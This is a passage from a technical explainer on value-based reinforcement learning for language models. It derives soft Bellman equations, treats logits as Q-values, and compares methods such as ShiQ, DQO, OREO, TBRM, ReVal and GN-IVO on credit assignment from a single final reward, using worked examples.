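Soft values also obey a Bellman equation of their own,

$$V_\beta(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\,e^{Q_\beta(s,a)/\beta}.$$

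*ShiQ* (Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for Q-learning on logits, proves this by working backwards from the last token. Since responses have a maximum length, the proof needs no discount factor. The log-sum-exp on the right replaces the maximum in the equation for $V^*$. *A short variational proof of equivalence between policy gradients and soft Q* (2017) points out that the log-sum-exp becomes the maximum again as $\beta$ approaches zero. A very large $\beta$ gives the reference model's ordinary values.

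| $\beta$ | Soft value at start | After A | After B | Optimal probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.931 | 0.978 | 0.839 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.620 | 0.865 | 0.295 | 0.639 |
| 10 | 0.512 | 0.808 | 0.208 | 0.515 |
| Very large | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

A small $\beta$ brings the values of good and bad prefixes close together, and the policy divides the remaining differences by $\beta$, which makes it sensitive to errors in those values. With the $\beta$ of 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*, an error of 0.01 in one action value would change that token's odds by a factor of about 22,000.

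### Reading the logits as action values

A language model computes a logit $\ell(s,a)$ for each possible next token and converts the logits to probabilities with the softmax function. In logarithms,

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = \ell(s,a) - v(s), \qquad v(s) = \log \sum_{a'} e^{\ell(s,a')}.$$

The optimal policy has the same form:

$$\log \pi_\beta(a \mid s) = \left[\frac{Q_\beta(s,a)}{\beta} + \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\right] - \frac{V_\beta(s)}{\beta}.$$

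If the logits equal the expression in square brackets, their log-sum-exp $v(s)$ equals the soft value divided by $\beta$, and ordinary sampling from the model follows the optimal policy. With $\beta = 1$, the logits at the start of the two-token problem would be $0.865 - 0.693 = 0.172$ for A and $0.295 - 0.693 = -0.398$ for B. Their exponentials, 1.187 and 0.672, add up to 1.859. The logarithm of this sum is the soft value, 0.620, and the probability of sampling A is $1.187 / 1.859 = 0.639$. TBRM, the method of Yuan and colleagues, interprets the logits the same way.

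Including the reference model's log-probability in the bracket avoids having to keep two models in memory. Clavier and colleagues point out that if the logits represented $Q_\beta$ alone, generating text would require both the trained model and the reference model.

However, next-token training depends only on the probabilities, which don't change when the same constant is added to every logit at a prefix. For example, adding 7 to both logits at the start leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises the log-sum-exp from 0.620 to 7.620. Pretraining therefore leaves one such constant undetermined at every prefix. The differences between logits at one prefix are meaningful, but the log-sum-exp may be unrelated to the chance of a correct answer, so reinforcement learning has to correct it.

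### Two results from 2017

The idea of using one network as both policy and value function is older than reasoning models. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, started from the relation between soft values and optimal probabilities, which for a KL penalty reads

$$V_\beta(s) - V_\beta(s') = r(s,a) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\beta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)}.$$

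They used an entropy bonus, which is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy, up to a constant. The equation holds for every action, including bad ones. Summing it over consecutive steps cancels the intermediate values, so it also relates the values at the two ends of any path, regardless of which policy chose the actions. This is why the last column of the response table contains 0.620 four times. Ordinary Q-learning lacks this property. For example, the response "A y" earns 0 even though $Q^*(A) = 1$, so its final score is a misleading target for the value of A.

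Nachum and colleagues also proved the converse: if a policy and a value function satisfy the equation for all states and actions, both are optimal. Their algorithm, path consistency learning, therefore minimises the squared difference between the two sides of the equation, using both new and old experience. In one version, a single network outputs the action values, and the algorithm computes both the policy and the state values from them. When transitions are random, the squared difference is a biased measure of the true error, but text generation avoids this problem because its transitions are deterministic. According to Clavier and colleagues, Guo and colleagues applied path consistency to a language model's logits in 2022, using an additional copy of the network to compute the targets.

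Schulman and colleagues found that soft Q-learning and policy gradients are closer than they look. Treat a whole response as one action again, and suppose a value-based learner fits its action value $Q_\theta$ to the score by minimising $\tfrac{1}{2}(Q_\theta - r)^2$. Since $Q_\theta = V_\theta + \beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, the average gradient over responses from the current policy is

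$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\bigl[(Q_\theta - r)\,\nabla Q_\theta\bigr] = -\beta\,\nabla J_\beta(\pi_\theta) + \bigl(V_\theta - J_\beta(\pi_\theta)\bigr)\,\nabla V_\theta.$$

The first term is the policy gradient multiplied by $-\beta$, so reducing the squared error increases the penalised reward. $V_\theta$ drops out of this term for the same reason any baseline does. The second term moves $V_\theta$ towards the penalised reward that the policy earns. Schulman and colleagues prove the same for multi-step problems, provided the target for each estimate stays fixed during the update. This result may explain why Q-learning can work even when its value estimates are very inaccurate.

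The equivalence holds on average over responses from the current policy, but it doesn't hold for responses from an older one. It also sets the weight of the value error relative to the policy gradient at $1/\beta$, which was 100 in their experiments on Atari games, where the usual setting was 0.5. At that weight, learning became unstable with either method. After they rescaled the gradients, the learning curves of Q-learning closely matched those of an actor-critic method. On responses from the current policy, a value-based loss of this kind is on average a policy gradient that learns its own baseline. If it outperforms an ordinary policy gradient with the same penalty, the reason must be lower noise, a better weighting or the use of older responses.

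### Values in models that never trained on them

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) applied this reasoning to language models and observed that every language model is the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. For any set of logits, subtracting the soft value one token later from each action value gives such a reward. For instance, the model before training is optimal for a reward of zero when it is its own reference. The constants that next-token training leaves undetermined correspond to different ways of distributing the reward along a response, all with the same optimal policy.

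The paper applies the result to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses where people preferred one to the other. By the equations above, the total reward of a response is the soft value of the prompt plus $\beta$ times the sum of the log-ratios. When DPO compares two responses to the same prompt, the soft value cancels, so DPO never has to estimate it. If the total reward of every possible response were known, it would determine the optimal policy and therefore the soft advantage of every token. With limited data, the credit each token gets depends on how well the model generalises.

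Rafailov and colleagues looked for this token-level credit assignment in a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained to summarise Reddit posts. In a summary of a post about a job offer of 38k, they changed the salary to 250k and the job to a management position. The log-ratios singled out both errors and changed little elsewhere. They also generated summaries with beam search, keeping the five most likely candidates at each step, which in theory is equivalent to a search guided by the value function. This raised the model's win rate by 10–15%, with GPT-4 as the judge, but larger searches produced longer and worse summaries. The credit-assignment evidence is qualitative, and short summaries differ greatly from the long derivations of reasoning models.

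Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, go further and claim that ordinary next-token training already teaches a model a useful reward. They start from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from the behaviour of an expert. One version of it looks for the $Q$ that maximises

$$\sum_{(s,a)} \Bigl[\,Q(s,a) - \alpha \log \sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/\alpha}\Bigr]$$

over the expert's actions, where $\alpha$ plays the role of $\beta$. Up to the factor $\alpha$, this sum is the log-probability of the training text, so the logits of a pretrained model already solve the problem. For a complete response, the implied reward is $\alpha$ times its log-probability plus a constant for the prompt. Li and colleagues call it the endogenous reward, and report that it beats prompting a model to act as a judge and can surpass reward models trained on human preferences.

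*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists near-optimal expert demonstrations among the proof's assumptions, and this is the weak point for verifiable tasks. In the two-token problem, a model trained on text with the original proportions would give "A x" and "B y" the same endogenous reward, because both have a probability of 0.4, although only "A x" is correct. Li and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect knowledge of the expert's policy can't identify the true reward, since many rewards explain the same behaviour. They therefore bound only the error in comparisons between two responses. The bound is $\alpha H \varepsilon / 2$, where $H$ is the length and $\varepsilon$ is the largest gap between the model's and the expert's log-probabilities. For 10,000 tokens and $\alpha = 1$, it guarantees nothing unless $\varepsilon$ is below 0.0002.

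### Why plain Q-learning fails on logits

If pretrained logits aren't yet the right values, Q-learning could in principle turn them into the right ones. The plain update computes a Bellman residual for each token,

$$r(s,a) + \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s) + \beta\,v(s') - \beta\,\ell(s,a),$$

and changes the logits to shrink its square. Clavier and colleagues show that this loss has the correct optimum if the data cover every response that the reference model could produce, but that it starts from a bad place and learns slowly.

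The undetermined constants cause the bad start. Training begins with the reference model's logits, for which the residual simplifies to $r(s,a) + \beta\,[v_{\mathrm{ref}}(s') - v_{\mathrm{ref}}(s)]$. Suppose that in the two-token problem, with $\beta = 1$, the log-sum-exp is 3 at the start and 5 after A. For the correct response "A x", the residual is $5 - 3 = 2$ for A and $1 - 5 = -4$ for x. The update therefore makes x less likely, although x completed a correct answer. If every reward were zero, the reference model would already be optimal, but the residuals would be 2 and −5, and the updates would still move the policy away from it.

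ShiQ (short for "shifted Q") repairs this with reward shaping, a technique from 1999 that adds a quantity to the reward at each step and takes it away at the next. Total rewards change only by a constant for each prompt, so the optimal policy stays the same. With the reference model's log-sum-exp as this quantity, the equation that the logits must satisfy becomes

$$\beta\,[\ell(s,a) - \ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)] = r(s,a) + \beta\,[v(s') - v_{\mathrm{ref}}(s')].$$

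Only differences from the reference model remain, and they are all zero at the start of training. The residuals for "A x" are therefore 0 and 1, and without a reward nothing changes. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Value-Based Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, found the same fault in TBRM and corrected it in their method, ReVal.

Learning is slow because of bootstrapping. When the only reward arrives at the end, the first update changes the estimate for the last token, and each later update reaches one token further back. With a table of values, a 10,000-token response would need 10,000 updates to change the estimate for its first token, and Clavier and colleagues expect neural networks to behave similarly. Q-learning on games often uses a slowly changing copy of the network to keep targets stable, but for language models this would mean holding a third large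 model in memory.

ShiQ borrows its remedy from path consistency learning. It sums the shaped equation from each prefix to the end of the response, which cancels the intermediate values, and minimises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r - \beta \sum_{k=t}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_k \mid s_k)} - \beta\,\bigl[v_\theta(s_t) - v_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_t)\bigr]\right)^{2}.$$

Every term now contains the final score, $r$, so all tokens receive a signal from the first update. That signal is imprecise at first because all log-ratios and value differences start at zero, so each term equals 1 in a correct response and 0 in a wrong one. The first update therefore works much like REINFORCE without a baseline. Credit assignment can become finer only as the values of different prefixes begin to differ.

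Clavier and colleagues tested the corrections by removing one at a time while training a 7-billion-parameter model. They trained it on existing responses to conversational prompts, scored by a reward model. Without reward shaping, the test loss started higher and the model earned less reward. Without the multi-step sums, the final score did not spread through the response. The complete method matched a competing method that needs pairs of responses to each prompt. These experiments support both corrections, but they did not test mathematical reasoning or use new responses generated by the model during training.

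A simpler variant, with one squared term for the whole response instead of one per token, did as well as the full loss in these single-turn tasks. The full method did better when rewards came at intermediate steps. In a small grid world with a reward of 4 at an intermediate square and 3 at the goal, only ShiQ consistently collected both. It also beat two competitors on tasks requiring several rounds of function calls, although the dataset had only 200 examples, 40 of them for testing.

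## How do value-based methods learn from a single reward at the end?

A value-based method can carry the final score back to earlier tokens in two ways. It can pass the score from token to token through its own value estimates, which assigns credit precisely once those estimates are accurate, but they are inaccurate at the start of training. It can also compare its estimate for each prefix directly with the final score, which works from the first update but adds noise from everything later in the response. The methods below differ mainly in how they handle this trade-off, and several end up close to policy gradients.

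Let $\rho_t = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$ be the log-ratio of token $t$, and let $\rho(\tau)$ be the sum of the log-ratios over a whole response $\tau$.

### One step at a time

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization*, proposed DQO, which learns from responses collected before training. It trains the policy together with a separate value network, $V_\phi$. In its basic form, both networks reduce the same squared residual for each token:

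$$\bigl(r(s_t,a_t) + V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t) - \beta\rho_t\bigr)^2.$$

This is the path consistency equation from 2017, applied to a single token. At the start of training the log-ratios are zero, so the residual is the change in estimated value that the token causes. Suppose the value network already output the reference model's true values in the two-token problem. The response "A y" would then push A up by $0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3$ and y down by 0.8. These are the exact advantages, so A gets credit even though the response failed.

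An untrained network does not help in this way. If it outputs zero everywhere, A is not updated until the score propagates back to it, one token per update, as in ShiQ's one-step loss.

Ji and colleagues therefore replaced the one-step target with a λ-return, a weighted average of targets computed one token ahead, two tokens ahead and so on. The weights shrink by a factor of λ with each additional token. At λ = 0 the λ-return is just the one-step target, and at λ = 1 it is the actual final score minus the penalties along the way. The best setting was λ = 1. Lowering it to 0.95 on a 7-billion-parameter model reduced accuracy from 64.5% to 60.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 24.9% to 22.6% on the harder MATH set.

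Over long responses, a λ of 0.95 gives very different targets from a λ of 1. A final score 200 tokens away gets a weight of less than 0.0001, so nearly all of the target consists of the network's own estimates. The best version of DQO doesn't bootstrap.

### The final score as the target for every prefix

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning*, arrived at nearly the same method, called OREO. It sums the path consistency equation from each prefix to the end of the response, and trains the value network to minimise

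$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl(V_\phi(s_t) - r + \beta\sum_{k=t}^{T}\rho_k\Bigr)^2.$$

OREO trains the policy to minimise the same squares, plus a term that keeps it close to the reference model. In the $t$-th square, however, it lets the gradient flow only through the log-ratio of token $t$ and treats the later log-ratios as constants. Otherwise the last token of a 10,000-token response would receive gradient from 10,000 squares and the first token from only one, as happens in ShiQ's loss.

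With this restriction, the push on each token is proportional to

$$r - \beta\sum_{k=t}^{T}\rho_k - V_\phi(s_t).$$

This is the final score, minus the remaining penalty, minus a baseline for the prefix. OREO's derivation starts from the Bellman equation, but it updates the policy as an actor-critic method does. DQO's update has the same form when λ = 1, except that it also weights each response by its probability under the current policy.

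In the two-token problem, a well-trained value network now gives y in "A y" a push of $0 - 0.8 = -0.8$, which is its exact advantage. But the push on A is $0 - 0.5 = -0.5$, because the target for A includes the effect of an unlucky second token. The value network removes the noise from earlier tokens, since their effect is already part of the prefix's value, but not the noise from later ones.

Examples from both DQO and OREO suggest that the learned values can locate errors. In one of DQO's training examples, a model wrote a false equation while solving a word problem about baseball cards. The estimated value fell from 0.67 to 0.10 at that line and then to nearly zero, but it later rose to 0.47 even though the response was still wrong. In an OREO example, an incorrect sum lowered the value from 0.82 to 0.39. The policy's log-ratios, which should contain the same information at the optimum,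 changed much less. On a harder problem, the value network scored the correct next step above a wrong one, while the log-ratios did the opposite.

These cases were selected, but a search experiment supports the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues generated solutions step by step and kept the seven partial solutions with the highest estimated values. Accuracy on MATH rose by 17.9% relative to always choosing the most likely token. Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy's output layer is too limited to express values well. A simpler explanation is that the log-ratios equal the soft advantages only once training reaches the optimum, whereas a value network can be useful long before then.

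The evidence on whether these values improve training is mixed. Wang and colleagues tried a version of OREO with one squared loss term for the whole response, using only the value at the prompt, and it did worse than the version with one term per token. A version with one term per reasoning step did about as well as the token-level version, and slightly better on GSM8K.

*Group-Normalized Implicit Value Optimization for Language Models* (Choi, Jang et al., 2026) found the opposite on writing tasks. DRO, a method similar to OREO that estimates only the value of the prompt, earned more reward than OREO in all six comparisons, which covered two models and three tasks. On mathematics, the two methods were close. Choi and colleagues attribute OREO's lower reward to inaccurate values at intermediate prefixes. If they are right, token-level values help only when the network can learn them accurately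 enough, which may depend on the task and the amount of data.

### One squared residual per response

TBRM needs no value network, because it reads values from the model's own logits. Its derivation begins with the token residual of plain Q-learning on logits. Yuan and colleagues reverse its sign and measure it in units of $1/\beta$. Since a logit is the log-probability plus the log-sum-exp, the residual is then

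$$\delta_t = v(s_t) - v(s_{t+1}) + \rho_t - \frac{r(s_t,a_t)}{\beta}.$$

Classical Bellman residual minimisation squares each of these residuals and then adds the squares. TBRM adds the residuals first and squares the total. The intermediate values cancel, the value after the last token is zero, and the loss for a response is

$$L_{\mathrm{TBRM}}(\tau) = \Bigl(v_\theta(s_1) + \rho(\tau) - \frac{r}{\beta}\Bigr)^2,$$

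where $s_1$ is the prompt.

The optimal policy of the two-token problem makes this loss zero. With $\beta = 1$, the value at the prompt is 0.620. The log-ratios of "A x" add up to $0.245 + 0.135 = 0.380$, so its residual is $0.620 + 0.380 - 1 = 0$. For "A y", the log-ratios add up to $0.245 - 0.865 = -0.620$, so the residual is $0.620 - 0.620 - 0 = 0$.

Conversely, if the loss is zero for every possible response to a prompt, then $\pi_\theta(\tau) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau)\,e^{r/\beta}\,e^{-v_\theta(s_1)}$. Probabilities must add up to 1, so $v_\theta(s_1)$ must equal $\log Z$, and the policy is the optimal one. Yuan and colleagues prove a more practical guarantee for finite data.

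However, the loss determines the value only at the prompt. Adding a constant to all the logits at any later prefix would not change the loss. After TBRM training, the log-sum-exp halfway through a response therefore need not be related to the chance of success from there.

### Its gradient is REINFORCE with a learned baseline

Gradient descent on TBRM's loss moves the weights in the direction

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\nabla L_{\mathrm{TBRM}} = \Bigl(\frac{r}{\beta} - \rho(\tau) - v_\theta(s_1)\Bigr)\Bigl(\nabla \log \pi_\theta(\tau) + \nabla v_\theta(s_1)\Bigr).$$

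The first bracket is a single number for the whole response. Multiplying it by $\beta$ gives the score minus both the KL penalty and a baseline, $\beta v_\theta(s_1)$. Since $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(\tau)$ is a sum with one term per token, every token gets the same coefficient, as in REINFORCE. The additional term, $\nabla v_\theta(s_1)$, adjusts the baseline.

When responses are newly sampled from the current policy, this update on average follows the policy gradient of the KL-regularised objective and also fits the baseline, as in the equivalence that Schulman and colleagues showed in 2017. The equivalence applies to TBRM's experiments because Yuan and colleagues sampled new responses from the current policy in every round.

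The following table compares the pushes on the two tokens of "A y". It assumes accurate values for the current policy and leaves out the KL penalty and constant factors.

| Method | Push on A | Push on y |
|---|---|---|
| Exact advantages | +0.3 | −0.8 |
| One-step bootstrapping | +0.3 | −0.8 |
| Final score with a value for each prefix (OREO, DQO at λ = 1) | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| One residual per response (TBRM) | −0.5 | −0.5 |

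TBRM gives the coarsest credit of the three methods. Yuan and colleagues nonetheless write that the learning procedure itself carries out credit assignment, and this is true in a particular sense. The responses "A x" and "A y" share their first token and the value at the prompt, so both residuals can be zero only if

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x \mid A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x \mid A)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid A)} = \frac{1}{\beta}.$$

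The entire difference in score must come from the second token. Comparing the responses that start with A with those that start with B determines the credit for the first token in the same way. Value-based methods assign credit to single steps by making many responses with common prefixes consistent with one another.

This works well when two tokens give only four possible responses. Long solutions to the same problem usually diverge early, and after that the model has to generalise from similar steps in other solutions. Policy-gradient methods that give every token equal credit also depend on this generalisation.

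### A correct answer worth 500

In all their experiments, Yuan and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.002, so a correct answer contributes $1/0.002 = 500$ to the residual. If the reference model solves a prompt half the time, the theoretical optimum multiplies the odds of success by $e^{500}$, or about $10^{217}$, so the model practically never fails. The value at the prompt is $500 + \log 0.5 = 499.3$. Correct responses have a log-ratio of only 0.7, since their probability doubles, but wrong ones have a log-ratio of −499.3.

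The next table shows the coefficient, $r/\beta - \rho(\tau) - v_\theta(s_1)$, at three points. The starting value of 20 is illustrative, because pretraining does not determine it.

| Situation | Value at the prompt | Coefficient, correct response | Coefficient, wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 20 | +480 | −20 |
| Value has reached the average, log-ratios still near zero | 250 | +250 | −250 |
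| Theoretical optimum | 499.3 | 0 | 0 |

At the start, the update resembles REINFORCE with almost no baseline. In the second row, it has the best simple baseline for this prompt, but the logits must rise by hundreds to get there. The third row is out of reach in practice because the coefficients of a correct and a wrong response to the same prompt differ by 500 unless their log-ratios also differ by 500. For responses at the experiments' length limit of 2,048 tokens, that requires an average gap of about 0.24 per token. A model that still fails regularly on a prompt doesn't have a gap that large between its typical correct and wrong responses.

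Training therefore stops after a limited number of policy-gradient steps, far from the point where the loss would be zero. The large coefficient need not make these steps large, because optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient. But the optimum of the Bellman equation is a poor guide to the policy that such a run produces.

### Estimating the value at the prompt from a group

Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was trained with a squared loss of the same shape. As Yuan and colleagues describe it, the method estimates the value at the prompt from several responses to it and doesn't read it from the logits:

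$$\Bigl(\frac{\widehat V}{\beta} + \rho(\tau) - \frac{r}{\beta}\Bigr)^2, \qquad \widehat V = \beta \log \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} e^{r_i/\beta}.$$

Here $\widehat V$ is the soft value with the expectation replaced by an average over the group. It is a constant in the gradient, so only the policy term remains, and the update is again REINFORCE with a KL penalty and a baseline.

Yuan and colleagues doubt that the estimate is accurate enough when the sampling policy is far from the optimal one. A simple calculation supports this doubt for small $\beta$. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.002, the true soft value is 0.991, because even rare successes dominate the expectation. But 96% of groups of four responses contain no correct response, and the estimate from each of those groups is 0.

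An accurate soft value would be a poor baseline anyway. If two of four responses are correct, $\widehat V$ is 0.999. The correct responses then have an advantage of about +0.001 and the wrong ones −0.999, so nearly all of the learning comes from failures. Subtracting the group's mean score gives +0.5 and −0.5 instead. According to the ReVal paper by Wang and colleagues, Kimi k1.5 uses this kind of reward normalisation in place of $\log Z$. GRPO subtracts the same baseline before dividing by the standard deviation.

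The ReVal paper tested a regression of this kind, with mean-subtracted scores and no value term. It was stable at $\beta = 0.2$ but not at 0.02 or 0.002, where the size of the gradient reached about 10,000. ReVal's own loss was more stable at 0.02. This instability may not carry over to Kimi's method, because the comparison kept the original reference model throughout. Kimi's method uses policy mirror descent, which measures the penalty from the latest policy, so the log-ratios restart from zero each round.

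### Does TBRM drift when there is no reward?

If every response scores zero, there is nothing to learn, and a model that starts as the reference model should stay as it is. Wang and colleagues call this requirement calibrated initialisation. With zero scores, TBRM's loss becomes

$$\bigl(v_\theta(s_1) + \rho(\tau)\bigr)^2.$$

At the start of training, all log-ratios are zero, but $v_\theta(s_1)$ still has the value it got from pretraining, so the loss is positive and the weights change. Wang and colleagues conclude that the reference policy isn't the optimum of TBRM's loss in this case. They also trained a model with all scores fixed at zero, and its KL divergence from the reference model did not return to zero over about 600 steps.

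The drift is real, but the conclusion about the optimum is too strong. Subtracting a constant from all the reference model's logits at the prompt, so that their log-sum-exp is zero, doesn't change the probabilities. Every log-ratio is still zero, and the loss is then zero for every response. No other policy achieves this, because zero loss on all responses requires $v_\theta(s_1) = \log Z$, and without rewards $Z = 1$. The problem is the starting point, as Clavier and colleagues had already found for the one-step loss.

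The drift arises from the gradient. At the start, all responses to a prompt have the same residual, $v_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_1)$. If it is positive, the update makes every sampled response less likely. Because the residual is the same for every response, its effects on their probabilities cancel on average, just as a baseline does not bias a policy gradient. The average update therefore only lowers the value at the prompt. But the model uses the same weights for the value and for its probabilities, so lowering the value also changes the probabilities. A small sample adds noise because the effects cancel only over many responses.

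ReVal repairs the starting point with the reward shaping that ShiQ uses. After summing over the response, only the shaping term at the prompt remains:

$$L_{\mathrm{ReVal}}(\tau) = \Bigl(v_\theta(s_1) - v_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_1) + \rho(\tau) - \frac{r}{\beta}\Bigr)^2.$$

When the scores are zero, this loss starts at zero and the model does not change. The optimal policy is the same as TBRM's. ReVal's loss equals the first squared term in ShiQ's loss, the one that begins at the prompt, up to a factor of $\beta^2$. The stepwise values cancel in the sum, so ReVal assigns credit as uniformly as TBRM does, although Wang and colleagues describe it as combining stepwise signals with a signal for the whole response.

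The repair matters more when $\beta$ is larger. With an initial value of 20, the unwanted push is 4% of a correct answer's contribution at $\beta = 0.002$, but 40% at 0.02. Because the log-ratios add up over the tokens, Wang and colleagues used a smaller $\beta$ for longer responses, with 0.002 for a model whose responses ran to about 5,000 tokens and 0.02 for one whose responses ran to about 600. The model with shorter responses became unstable at 0.002 and barely moved from the reference model at 0.2.

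The repair also prevents the model from learning from wrong responses at the start of training, when ReVal's coefficient is $1/\beta$ for a correct response and zero for a wrong one. Wang and colleagues write that a wrong response only pulls the policy back towards the reference model. This is accurate at first, but their gradient formula omits $\nabla v_\theta(s_1)$, the term that trains the baseline. Once the value at the prompt has risen above its initial level, wrong responses also get a negative push.

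In practice, the learned value seems to rise too slowly. When Wang and colleagues subtracted the group's mean from each score, the 7-billion-parameter model did better than with plain scores of 1 and 0. If the learned value had been a good baseline, the subtraction should have made little difference. Scoring wrong answers as −1 did not bring the same improvement and could make the results worse.

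Progress on this model also stopped after about 200 steps unless the team replaced the reference model with the current policy. Replacing it every 200 steps worked best. Wang and colleagues attribute the stall to growing log-ratios, which offset the reward term. At $\beta = 0.02$ and 600 tokens, an average log-ratio of 0.08 per token adds up to 48, which nearly cancels the 50 that a correct answer contributes. With mean-subtracted scores and a reference model that follows the policy, ReVal's update on fresh responses is very close to that of a group-based policy gradient. ReVal differs in that it also replays stored responses.

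### Matching prefixes across a group

GN-IVO (Group-Normalized Implicit Value Optimization), the method of Choi and colleagues, tries to get values for prefixes without a value network and without estimating $Z$. It uses the fact that the optimal policy reweights prefixes in the same way as whole responses. If $s$ is any prefix that continues the prompt,

$$\frac{\pi_\beta(s \mid s_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s \mid s_1)} = \frac{e^{V_\beta(s)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

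$Z$ is the same for all prefixes of one prompt, so it cancels when the method compares them. In the two-token problem with $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy chooses A first with probability 0.639 and B first with probability 0.361. The reference model gives A and B equal probability, so $\ln(0.639/0.361) \approx 0.57$ is the difference between the soft values after A (0.865) and after B (0.295).

GN-IVO samples $G$ responses from the latest policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, which also serves as the reference. It picks a random length $t$ and cuts every response off after $t$ steps. A step is a token in writing tasks and a labelled step of the solution in mathematics. The loss is a cross-entropy between two distributions over the group:

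$$L_{\text{GN-IVO}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{G} w_i \log q_i(t), \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\beta}}, \qquad q_i(t) = \frac{\pi_\theta(s^{i}_{t})/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(s^{i}_{t})}{\sum_j \pi_\theta(s^{j}_{t})/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(s^{j}_{t})}.$$

The weights $w_i$ come from the final scores, and $q_i(t)$ measures how much the policy has raised the probability of prefix $s^i_t$ relative to the others. A prefix may lead to a correct answer by luck, but over many samples its scores average out to its value. Choi and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimizing the loss recovers the soft value of every prefix up to a constant for each prompt and length, and these constants don't affect the policy.

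The proof uses the raw weights, $e^{r_i/\beta}$. In practice, the method divides them by the group's total for stability, as in the formula above, which changes the target. Suppose a group has one prefix that succeeds half the time and another that succeeds 10% of the time, and $\beta$ is close to zero. The raw weights would give a split of 83 to 17 for the better prefix, in line with the true values. The normalised weights give an average split of only 70 to 30, because groups in which both prefixes fail now count as much as the others and pull the target towards an even split.

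Taking the gradient shows how GN-IVO differs from TBRM:

$$-\nabla L_{\text{GN-IVO}} = \sum_{i=1}^{G}\bigl(w_i - q_i(t)\bigr)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(s^{i}_{t}).$$

The coefficient can vary along a response because $q_i(t)$ depends on the prefix. If the policy has already raised the probability of an opening enough, that probability gets no further increase, but the probabilities of later steps in the same response still can. TBRM uses a single coefficient for the whole response, set by comparing the total log-ratio with the final score.

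This difference appears only after the policy has moved away from $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$. At the first update on a batch, every $q_i(t)$ equals $1/G$, so all steps in a prefix get the same push, $w_i - 1/G$. Taken literally, the published algorithm makes one update per round and then resets $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, so the difference never appears. As in TBRM, credit for a single step then comes from responses that share a prefix.

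Even so, the first update differs from GRPO's in two ways. First, earlier steps in a response get more weight because they belong to more of its prefixes. Second, the update weights problems differently. With scores of 1 and 0 and a small $\beta$, each of $k$ correct responses has a weight of about $1/k$. The update for complete responses is then the difference between the average gradients of correct and wrong responses, multiplied by the share of wrong ones. In a group of eight, this multiplier is 0.88 with one correct response, 0.50 with four and 0.13 with seven. GRPO's multipliers are 0.33, 0.50 and 0.33, so GN-IVO puts much more emphasis on hard problems.

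Choi and colleagues tested whether using prefixes helps by comparing GN-IVO with a variant that treats the whole response as one step. Across the three writing tasks and two models, the full method earned more reward in five of six comparisons, and the results were nearly equal in the sixth, a summarisation task with short outputs. The gain may come from better values for prefixes or from the greater weight on early tokens, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. They don't report the one-step variant for mathematics, so the full method's advantage over other methods there could also come from how it weights problems.

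## Is it enough to evaluate one fixed policy instead of improving step by step?

Evaluating one fixed policy is enough in principle. When every score is 0 or 1, the exact values of almost any fixed policy can be used to find a correct response, even if that policy picks tokens at random. In practice, the choice of policy matters a great deal because an algorithm has to estimate the values from samples, and a policy that almost never succeeds produces too few correct responses for a useful estimate.

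### Evaluate, improve, evaluate again

Most reinforcement learning algorithms alternate between policy evaluation, which estimates how well the current policy does, and policy improvement, which shifts the policy towards actions with better estimates. The improved policy has different values, so the evaluation starts again. This loop is called generalised policy iteration. For reasoning models, the evaluation usually comes from PPO's critic or GRPO's group mean, as *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) notes.

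In the two-token problem, suppose training has progressed until the model opens with A 80% of the time and picks x with probability 0.9 after A and 0.6 after B. The value at the start has risen from 0.5 to 0.84, and the advantage of A has shrunk from +0.3 to $0.9 - 0.84 = +0.06$. A critic that still outputs the old values gives A an advantage of +0.3, five times the correct value, so an algorithm that bootstraps from it will push the model towards A much too hard.

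He et al. blame this moving target for unstable training and for the shrinking variety of responses. The criticism fits PPO better than GRPO, which stores no value estimates that could go out of date. For GRPO, the loop's drawback is that every round needs new groups of responses. Its advantage is that correct responses become more common as the policy improves, whereas a fixed policy that solves a problem 1% of the time will always need about a hundred attempts per success.

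### Guiding a frozen model with Q♯

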